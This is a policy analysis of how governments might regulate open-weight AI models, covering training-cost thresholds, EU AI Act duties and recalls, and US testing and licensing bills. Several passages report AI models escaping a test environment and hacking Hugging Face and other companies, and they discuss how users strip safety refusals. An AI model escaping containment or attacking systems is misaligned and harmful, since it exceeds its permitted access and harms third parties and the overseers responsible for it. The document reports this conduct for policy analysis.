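The leading companies spend far more. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. Final runs are only a small part of the expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent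 $141 million and $216 million respectively over one-year periods. Low reported training costs for well-known models therefore call for some caution. After reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive said that the number was not official and that much of the cost lay in research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

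A licence for training capable models would therefore apply to a small number of organisations. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some strong open-weight models. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion weights for each token, and its main training covered 15.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight used, per token, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-fiftieth of the threshold. A government could set the threshold lower and still deal mostly with companies and well-funded laboratories.

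Modifying a model at home takes so little computation that no sensible threshold would cover it. A licensing system that covered it would also cover students and small businesses adapting a model to their own documents.

#### What could put training within reach

Better methods are the most likely way for individuals to get around a training licence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast they reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, all of which are roughly a factor of three or four each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the computation needed to reach a level somebody else has already reached. It forecasts a reduction by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with wide uncertainty. If Arcee's $20 million cost fell by a factor of three each year, it would take a little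 over six years to reach $20,000, which a determined enthusiast might pay. If it fell by a factor of 20 each year, it would take less than two and a half years.

By then the best models would be much more capable, and Epoch AI has forecast that the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when better models exist, although people may have better defences.

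Individuals could also pool their computers over the internet to train models. According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as Grok 4. The group concludes that pooled training will probably never match the frontier but could grow much larger (summarised in Import AI, 2026). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that pooled training would have no central point of control, whereas conventional training takes place in a few large data centres that are easy to detect.

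### Would only outlaws have the models?

In summer 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently excluded open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposed the exclusion in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to test them as it tests closed models and to ban those that fail.

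Critics object that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies, since criminals would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, "only outlaws will have guns". He replies that governments have banned guns anyway and made the public much safer. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, even though some people still break those laws. He adds that people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can regulate those businesses. A banned model might still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would avoid it. He accepts that servers and developers abroad are a real gap in enforcement, and suggests cooperating with China and making access to the American market conditional on safety tests.

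Abuse images support his case better than guns do because, like model weights, they are files that people can copy for free. Prohibition has not eliminated them, but it gives the police grounds to act and websites a reason to remove them.

MacCarthy's point about servers holds for large models but not small ones. The government could order cloud companies not to run a banned model of K3's size, if those companies could tell what their customers were running. But someone with a copy of a model like Muse Glimmer would not need a cloud company. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Restrictions on servers might therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by only about a year, unless the ban also stopped developers, including foreign ones, from publishing smaller models with that ability.

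MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Some people think testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. But the provider of a closed model may notice and intervene. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a more careful version of the outlaw argument. It says that restrictions alone push people towards models and services that are harder to see and govern, citing the spread of compressed copies and customers' switch to foreign services. It still supports some restrictions, and recommends combining release rules and safety tests with checks on hardware and oversight by institutions. MacCarthy's plan could form part of that.

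Some gun-rights supporters accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a newsletter issue written just after Claude Fable 5 returned to service, grants that AI is dangerous but opposes regulating it. The writers read the Second Amendment as endorsing the wide spread of dangerous technology, on the theory that the good it does will solve the problems it causes. They want the public to think about rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI in the same way. Their main evidence is the internet, which they consider dangerous, almost unregulated and enormously beneficial.

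The Second Amendment protects a right to "arms", so a developer relying on it would have to argue that its model is a weapon, even if the model is designed for office work. American gun law requires gun businesses to hold licences and run background checks on their customers, so even a successful claim would not rule out all regulation.

As a policy argument, the comparison depends on whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a company can use the same model as an attacker to find and repair flaws in its own systems. It is much less plausible in biology, because one person might release a virus long before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine.

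### Medicines, aircraft, chemicals and encryption

Medicines are a more obvious example than guns for a government that wants to test a product before its release. A company normally cannot sell a new medicine in the US or the EU until a regulator has reviewed clinical trial evidence and approved it for particular conditions. Trials test whether a fixed substance helps with a named illness at a stated dose, whereas nobody can list all of K3's uses, and a user can modify the model in an afternoon.

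Medicine makers must also report harmful side effects after approval. Farahany cites a proposal by Daniel Ho of Stanford University for similar reports on AI, so that governments can act on real harms rather than guesses. Reports on an open-weight model could inform decisions about later releases, but the developer could not recall the weights already released.

Aviation offers a closer match for a product with many identical copies. Regulators certify an airliner's design once, and each aircraft must conform to it. Major design changes need further approval. In the United States, people who build most of an aircraft themselves, often from a kit, can fly it without certifying the design, but they must register it, pass an inspection and accept limits such as a ban on carrying paying passengers. These rules are stricter than those for homemade guns, and they work partly because an aircraft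 is hard to hide. An inspector has no comparable way to discover that someone has fine-tuned a model on a laptop.

The EU's rules on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people can make bombs, deal better with harmless uses. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12%. Members of the public may buy stronger solutions only with a licence, which some countries issue for concentrations up to a higher limit. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A government could similarly leave most models alone and restrict only those above a certain level of ability in biology or hacking. The reporting duty would suit closed models, whose operators can see repeated requests, but it would work poorly for downloads, because a downloader needs the file only once, whereas a bomb-maker who runs out of peroxide has to buy more.

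Encryption software, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them, is the closest physical match to model weights, since it too is a file. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Some American companies sold a strong version at home and a weaker one abroad. Foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption, copies of American programs spread over the internet, and plaintiffs argued in court that code was speech. Software companies also complained of lost sales, and in 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions. One reader of *OSD 384* commented that the campaign against the controls succeeded "by being impossible to stop more than any legal argument".

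That history is a good reason to doubt that export controls could contain weights that are already public. It is less relevant to controls before release. A few skilled programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so restricting American companies did not keep it from anyone for long. Nobody can recreate K3 that way, and the few organisations that can train a model like it are much easier to supervise.

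### Which rules for goods can carry over

The parts of goods regulation that apply before release transfer best to model weights. A government can license or register developers while training remains expensive. It can test one version of a model for everyone who will receive a copy, as aviation regulators do with an aircraft design. It can also reserve the strictest rules for dangerous abilities, as the precursor rules do for concentrated chemicals. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of this kind, in which developers may release a model more openly if they have shown it is safe enough.

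Some duties can continue after release. Developers can report serious incidents, and companies that sell modified models can take on a manufacturer's responsibilities because they have customers and an address. Private fine-tuners can't realistically meet the same duties, though a rule could apply when they upload their models.

Gun rules that depend on tracking each item do not carry over to published weights. These include serial numbers, checks on every new owner, customs inspections, confiscation and recalls. The provider of a closed model can achieve much the same effect by controlling user accounts.

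## Placing on the market: how EU law treats a model as a product

The EU's AI Act already regulates language models much like goods. It borrows from European product safety law, which requires a company that supplies a toy or a lift to make sure it is safe, keep documents to prove it, and answer to the authorities. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

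Just before that, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the duties of model developers, the open-source exemption or the Commission's powers to fine developers and recall models. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

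### First supply

The duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count downloads, programming interfaces, chatbots, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own computers as ways to do this. The developer has the same basic duties whether it supplies a file or a subscription, so applying the Act does not depend on the goods-or-services question that American courts have struggled with.

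When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not Hugging Face. The AI Act also covers developers outside Europe, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows no change to that rule. A foreign developer can avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding use in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and must document the model despite not having trained it.

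The model rules differ from ordinary product law in two main ways. First, no official or testing body has to approve a general-purpose model before release, whereas a lift needs a conformity assessment and a CE mark before anyone can sell it. Second, a model developer's duties last for the model's whole "lifecycle", while a lift manufacturer has largely finished its work by the time of sale. The Commission counts the lifecycle from the start of the main training run and includes all the developer's later work on the model, so under this definition Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is legally the same model as K3.

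This has an awkward result for open weights. If Europeans could use Moonshot's service from the day it opened, K3 reached the EU market that day. Publishing the weights eleven days later was not a new placing on the market, although that was when Moonshot gave up control. The guidelines partly address this by calling for developers of the most capable models to assess risks more thoroughly before "key decisions" in the lifecycle, and it is hard to think of a more important one than publishing the weights.

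### The open-source exemption

The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10²³ operations to train. That much computation is typical for a model with about a billion weights. Training Karpathy's $73 model took thousands of times fewer operations.

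Some developers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the list, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
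| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy and the summary remain because weights reveal little about the data behind them.

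To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Kimi K3 does not qualify because large businesses need a separate agreement to sell access to it, and the Commission says that requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses disqualifies a model. Many models that newspapers call open source therefore count as ordinary commercial models for this purpose.

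A developer can sell optional services alongside the free weights and keep the exemption, provided that the free version remains fully usable. As safety measures, the Commission also allows an exempt developer to verify the identity of people who download the model, if it does not discriminate unfairly between them, and to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. The Product Liability Directive is less favourable to developers that sell optional services alongside free weights.

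Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the exemption exists because a developer no longer controls the use of weights it has released, so some duties pass to whoever deploys them. This fits the general pattern of the Act but not the details of the exemption. The duties it removes are mostly paperwork, which a developer can still do after losing control of the weights. The Commission argues more convincingly that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and instructions already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for.

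### Models with systemic risk

That reasoning fails when the danger lies in what a model can do. Publishing the weights may help researchers find a model's dangerous abilities, but it does not stop criminals from using those abilities. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, such as serious harm to public health or security. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the open-source exemption then no longer applies.

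Training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. By the same rule of thumb (six operations per token for each weight used), K3 would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2-Horizon's main training used. A company planning to compete with the best models will probably be covered.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not remove the classification because of safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request still counts as a systemic risk, and its refusals count only as a way of reducing that risk. This is clearly right for open weights, because users can remove the refusals.

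Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that these developers must address. This duty lasts throughout the model's lifecycle, but for copies already downloaded, a developer like Moonshot can do little more than publish a better version and a warning. It must also protect the weights from theft, although this serves little purpose after it has released them publicly.

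The Act does not forbid publishing a model with systemic risk. But a developer that knows it cannot reduce the risks later has to show, before it publishes, that those risks are acceptable even though users can alter the weights. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with the refusals removed is an example of the evidence it would need.

A small model trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, may fall below the threshold because the guidelines do not count the computation used to train the larger model. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from Muse Spark. Glimmer has about 30 billion weights, and its own training would need some 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk. It could also argue that Glimmer is legally part of Spark, since the Commission's broad definition of a model is meant to deal with techniques such as distillation.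 The guidelines do not settle whether Glimmer is part of Spark, which matters because models of this size are the ones people can run at home.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

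Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights on one billion tokens, a large amount for an individual, takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold. On data-centre chips that achieve 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $600, and reaching the threshold would cost about $3 million.

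The number of weights is the same on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out. The result therefore depends on whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means more than five trillion.

A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original took instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. The second figure is much lower than the threshold in the example, but fine-tuning on a billion tokens would still use only about one-eightieth of that computation.

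The Commission chose a relative threshold so that modifying a small model would not be treated more harshly than modifying a large one. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. A company whose modification meets the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company takes on all the resulting duties.

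Computation is a reasonable measure of new ability but a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation. O'Brien and colleagues used less than a thousandth as much text as in the original training when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. Neither change would make the person who made it a provider under the one-third test.

The one-third threshold is only an indication. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model does so. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the threshold, so a small company could fairly say that it had relied on this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act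 means.

The other way is to hold the original developer responsible. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks of such a large modification, which implies that the developer can foresee the risks of smaller ones. Developers who publish weights know that people will remove the refusals, so a developer of a model with systemic risk should include this in its risk assessment. This seems the better reading, because the developer can test for the problem once, which thousands of hobbyists cannot do.

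### Private use

The Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional use of AI systems from the duties of a "deployer", its term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer at home to plan a holiday has no duties under the Act, even if they first remove the model's refusals. A self-employed translator who uses the same model for clients is a deployer, though the duties are light unless the use is high-risk.

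The exemption covers using a system but not supplying one commercially, so a hobbyist who sells access to a modified model cannot rely on it. A hobbyist who uploads the model for free usually has no duties under the Act anyway, because the upload is not part of a commercial activity and the fine-tuning took too little computation to trigger them. The Act may then give nobody a duty to consider what the altered version can do, unless the original model has systemic risk.

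Regulators would find it hard to supervise such people even if the law covered them. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests controlling some of the data instead. It argues that the specialised datasets needed to make a model dangerous, in biology for example, are often harder to get than the model. Such controls could work for rare laboratory data, but they could not stop people from removing a model's refusals, which requires no rare data.

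#### Sexual images

One new rule does take account of how a developer releases its system. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification".

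A developer that publishes an image generator with no safeguards could therefore break the law. If a user has to retrain the model before it will produce such images, the developer has a good defence. The developer's position is less clear if the user only has to delete a filter from the accompanying software, which may take a minute. The European Union explains in the amending law that when people get round the safeguards, the corrections a developer must make depend on what is reasonable for its system, including whether the release was open-source. Legislators thus accepted that a developer cannot correct a downloaded copy the way it can correct a website.

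The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to make these images. Since the Act does not treat private users as deployers, the ban does not seem to cover a man at home who makes such images of a neighbour. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the amendment leaves in place.

### Recalling a file

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling what customers already have. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

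Both measures work on a closed model because the developer can switch it off for every European customer within hours, much as Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 under the American order. With an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer close its own service and remove the weights from its Hugging Face page. Companies that sell access to the model might also stop, to avoid trouble with regulators. But the Commission's order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

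The Act defines a recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming" to get the system back or disable it. If the same definition applies to models, a developer could comply by making a serious effort, even if it couldn't recover or disable every copy. It could warn known customers, publish a replacement and ask hosts to delete copies. Those steps would mainly protect companies that had downloaded the model in good faith.

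An order would do far more good before the weights are public. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission early, so it should know which ones to examine, but they can publish without waiting for its answer. K3 was a closed model for eleven days, which would have given the Commission very little time to request access, test the model, hear Moonshot's side and issue an order.

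### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. The office made its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on models and from whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

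The first serious test came from closed developers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in connection with specific incidents.

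In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the Commission's response. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, but that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. The Act is built around placing models on the market, so it is not well suited to accidents during development. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, the developer can argue that there is no product yet. The Commission can answer that the lifecycle of a model with systemic risk starts with its main training run.

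These cases are a poor guide to how the Commission would treat an open-weight model, because it knew whom to question and both companies controlled the models concerned. With a model like K3, it would have to deal with Moonshot, a developer in China, and the incident might involve a copy that Moonshot had never seen.

Supervision is also more divided for open-weight models. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. When another company builds an app on downloaded weights, the AI Office still supervises the model's developer, but a national authority normally supervises the app. Many of those authorities were not ready. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states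 had named their contact point to the Commission, though the deadline was August 2025.

### Software stewards

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act offers a possible middle category between commercial developers and hobbyists. It sets security requirements for hardware and software, from smart doorbells to operating systems. Manufacturers must design their products securely and fix flaws for as long as they support them. That would be too much for many of the foundations that look after free software, so the law gives these "open-source software stewards" fewer duties.

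A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. It must have a written security policy, help developers deal with flaws and cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that it helps develop the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Under the law as adopted, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of the rest on 11 December 2027.

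Few model developers would qualify as the law stands. Moonshot and Meta look more like manufacturers because they supply their models commercially. The law also defines software as computer code, so a file of weights may not count as software. The duties concern security flaws, not whether a model will help a user commit a crime.

Legislators could still copy the idea for models. They could require a non-profit such as AI2, or a group that maintains a popular modified model, to publish a safety policy, accept reports of dangerous behaviour, pass serious ones to the AI Office and release corrected weights. Many volunteers could manage these duties, though few could meet all those of a provider. Stewardship would work less well for models than for ordinary software, because most software users want the latest fix, while some people would prefer the uncorrected model. It would mainly help users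 such as schools and hospitals, which would at least learn that a safer version existed.

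## Permission before release: US testing bills, export controls and the free-speech objection

The European Commission can examine a model before release, but developers do not need its approval. American legislators are considering whether to go further, and their proposals involve three degrees of control. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish information about a model but does not restrict its release. A testing rule requires someone other than the developer to examine the model, and may let the government intervene if the results are bad. A licensing rule forbids release until the government gives permission.

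The choice between them matters most for open-weight models, because a power that starts on release day has started too late.

### State laws require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law for "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report before releasing or modifying such a model. The report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. Developers must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

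Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the law covers making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. An open-weight developer therefore owes the same report as a closed one. But California cannot stop the release, whatever the report contains. A developer that reported a serious danger and published the weights anyway would still comply with SB 53, although its report would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued it for negligence.

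The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the two states' laws define frontier models and catastrophic risk in largely the same way, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315.

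That threshold is ten times the EU's and probably excludes most open-weight models. By the usual rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than ten times the number used in K2-Horizon's main training. Neither state holds a hobbyist responsible for a modified copy, because the duties fall on whoever did the original large-scale training.

### A voluntary review

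The federal government began with voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, which President Trump set up in early June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The reviews include a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

If the purpose is safety, the reported exclusion of open-weight models, to which MacCarthy objected, gets the priorities backwards, because the government can still correct a mistake about a closed model later. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese and unlikely to volunteer a model to American officials, which is a practical excuse for the exclusion. But the government doesn't always need their cooperation. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights.

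The approach has since become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. Such an informal system works on American companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House, but it has much less influence over developers in China.

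### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached".

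Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly audit and register with the department. Like an American gun manufacturer's licence, registration identifies the maker but does not establish that the product is safe.

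Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to undergo continuing assessment. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the department licenses, to examine their safety practices and report at least every six months. The models themselves would not need a licence.

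#### How the bill treats published weights

The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights qualifies. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release creates a need for a new risk assessment. This handles a case like K3's better than EU law does, because a developer that opened a service and published the weights eleven days later would need a second report for the weights. The EU treats both steps as one placing on the market.

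However, the developer may publish its report "concurrently with" the model. A company could put the weights and the report online at the same time, and officials would learn of the danger when everyone else did. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but by then people would have copied the weights. A waiting period between the report and the release of weights would fix this with little burden on developers, and K3's history suggests that at least one of them already waits voluntarily.

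The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but it would help much less to point to a rival's open-weight model, as OpenAI did in part when it released gpt-oss.

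The bill's computing threshold will become less effective as methods improve. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that officials may raise the threshold, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then publish an equally dangerous model without having to report it.

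#### Emergency orders

The "stick" is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order restricting its development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if time is too short. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

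A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can mean ten years in prison.

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order extends to any model made from the original weights by fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's answers. If the government issued an order against Meta's closed Muse Spark, for instance, Meta could not avoid it by training and publishing another small imitation like Muse Glimmer.

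The order covers modified versions of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. Someone who has already downloaded the weights and fine-tunes them independently may therefore continue. A frontier developer's reporting duties would not apply to this person either, because they have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In effect, the bill holds nobody responsible for what independent users do with their modified versions.

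One clause seems to respond to the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. It would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. A developer could sue over any such restriction imposed another way. The clause would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also stop the government from using a broader law when the emergency procedure was too slow to handle a danger.

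### Weaker and stronger drafts

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same measure of harm, 50 people or $1 billion, and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

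Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

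Court cases work better for regulating closed models than open-weight ones. The operator of a closed model can add a classifier or restrict access while the judge considers the evidence. If an open-weight developer publishes the weights before the judge rules, an order in the government's favor may change very little.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, want the government to do the testing. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

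Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Most of this would start 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately.

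Some critics say the bill would end open-weight release. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' summary mentions a ban on publishing weights, and a small model like Muse Glimmer is an unlikely target for a law about frontier models. The critics' fear is more realistic for the most capable models if evaluators test them with their refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology might then pass only if its developer offered it as a service instead of releasing the weights.

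Even that method of testing would end open release only for models whose sole protection is refusing harmful requests. It would also give developers a strong reason to filter training data or remove dangerous modules.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. How this would apply to downloaded models is less clear. The developer might have to pay if an AI agent running on someone's home computer attacked a company without instructions, but probably not if the owner told it to attack, because the action would then be intended.

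#### A licence, and an earlier attempt

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of these measures that would establish a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing. Licensing solves the problem of timing, because the weights stay private if officials delay or do not respond. The main drawback for honest developers is that they would have to wait even when their model was harmless.

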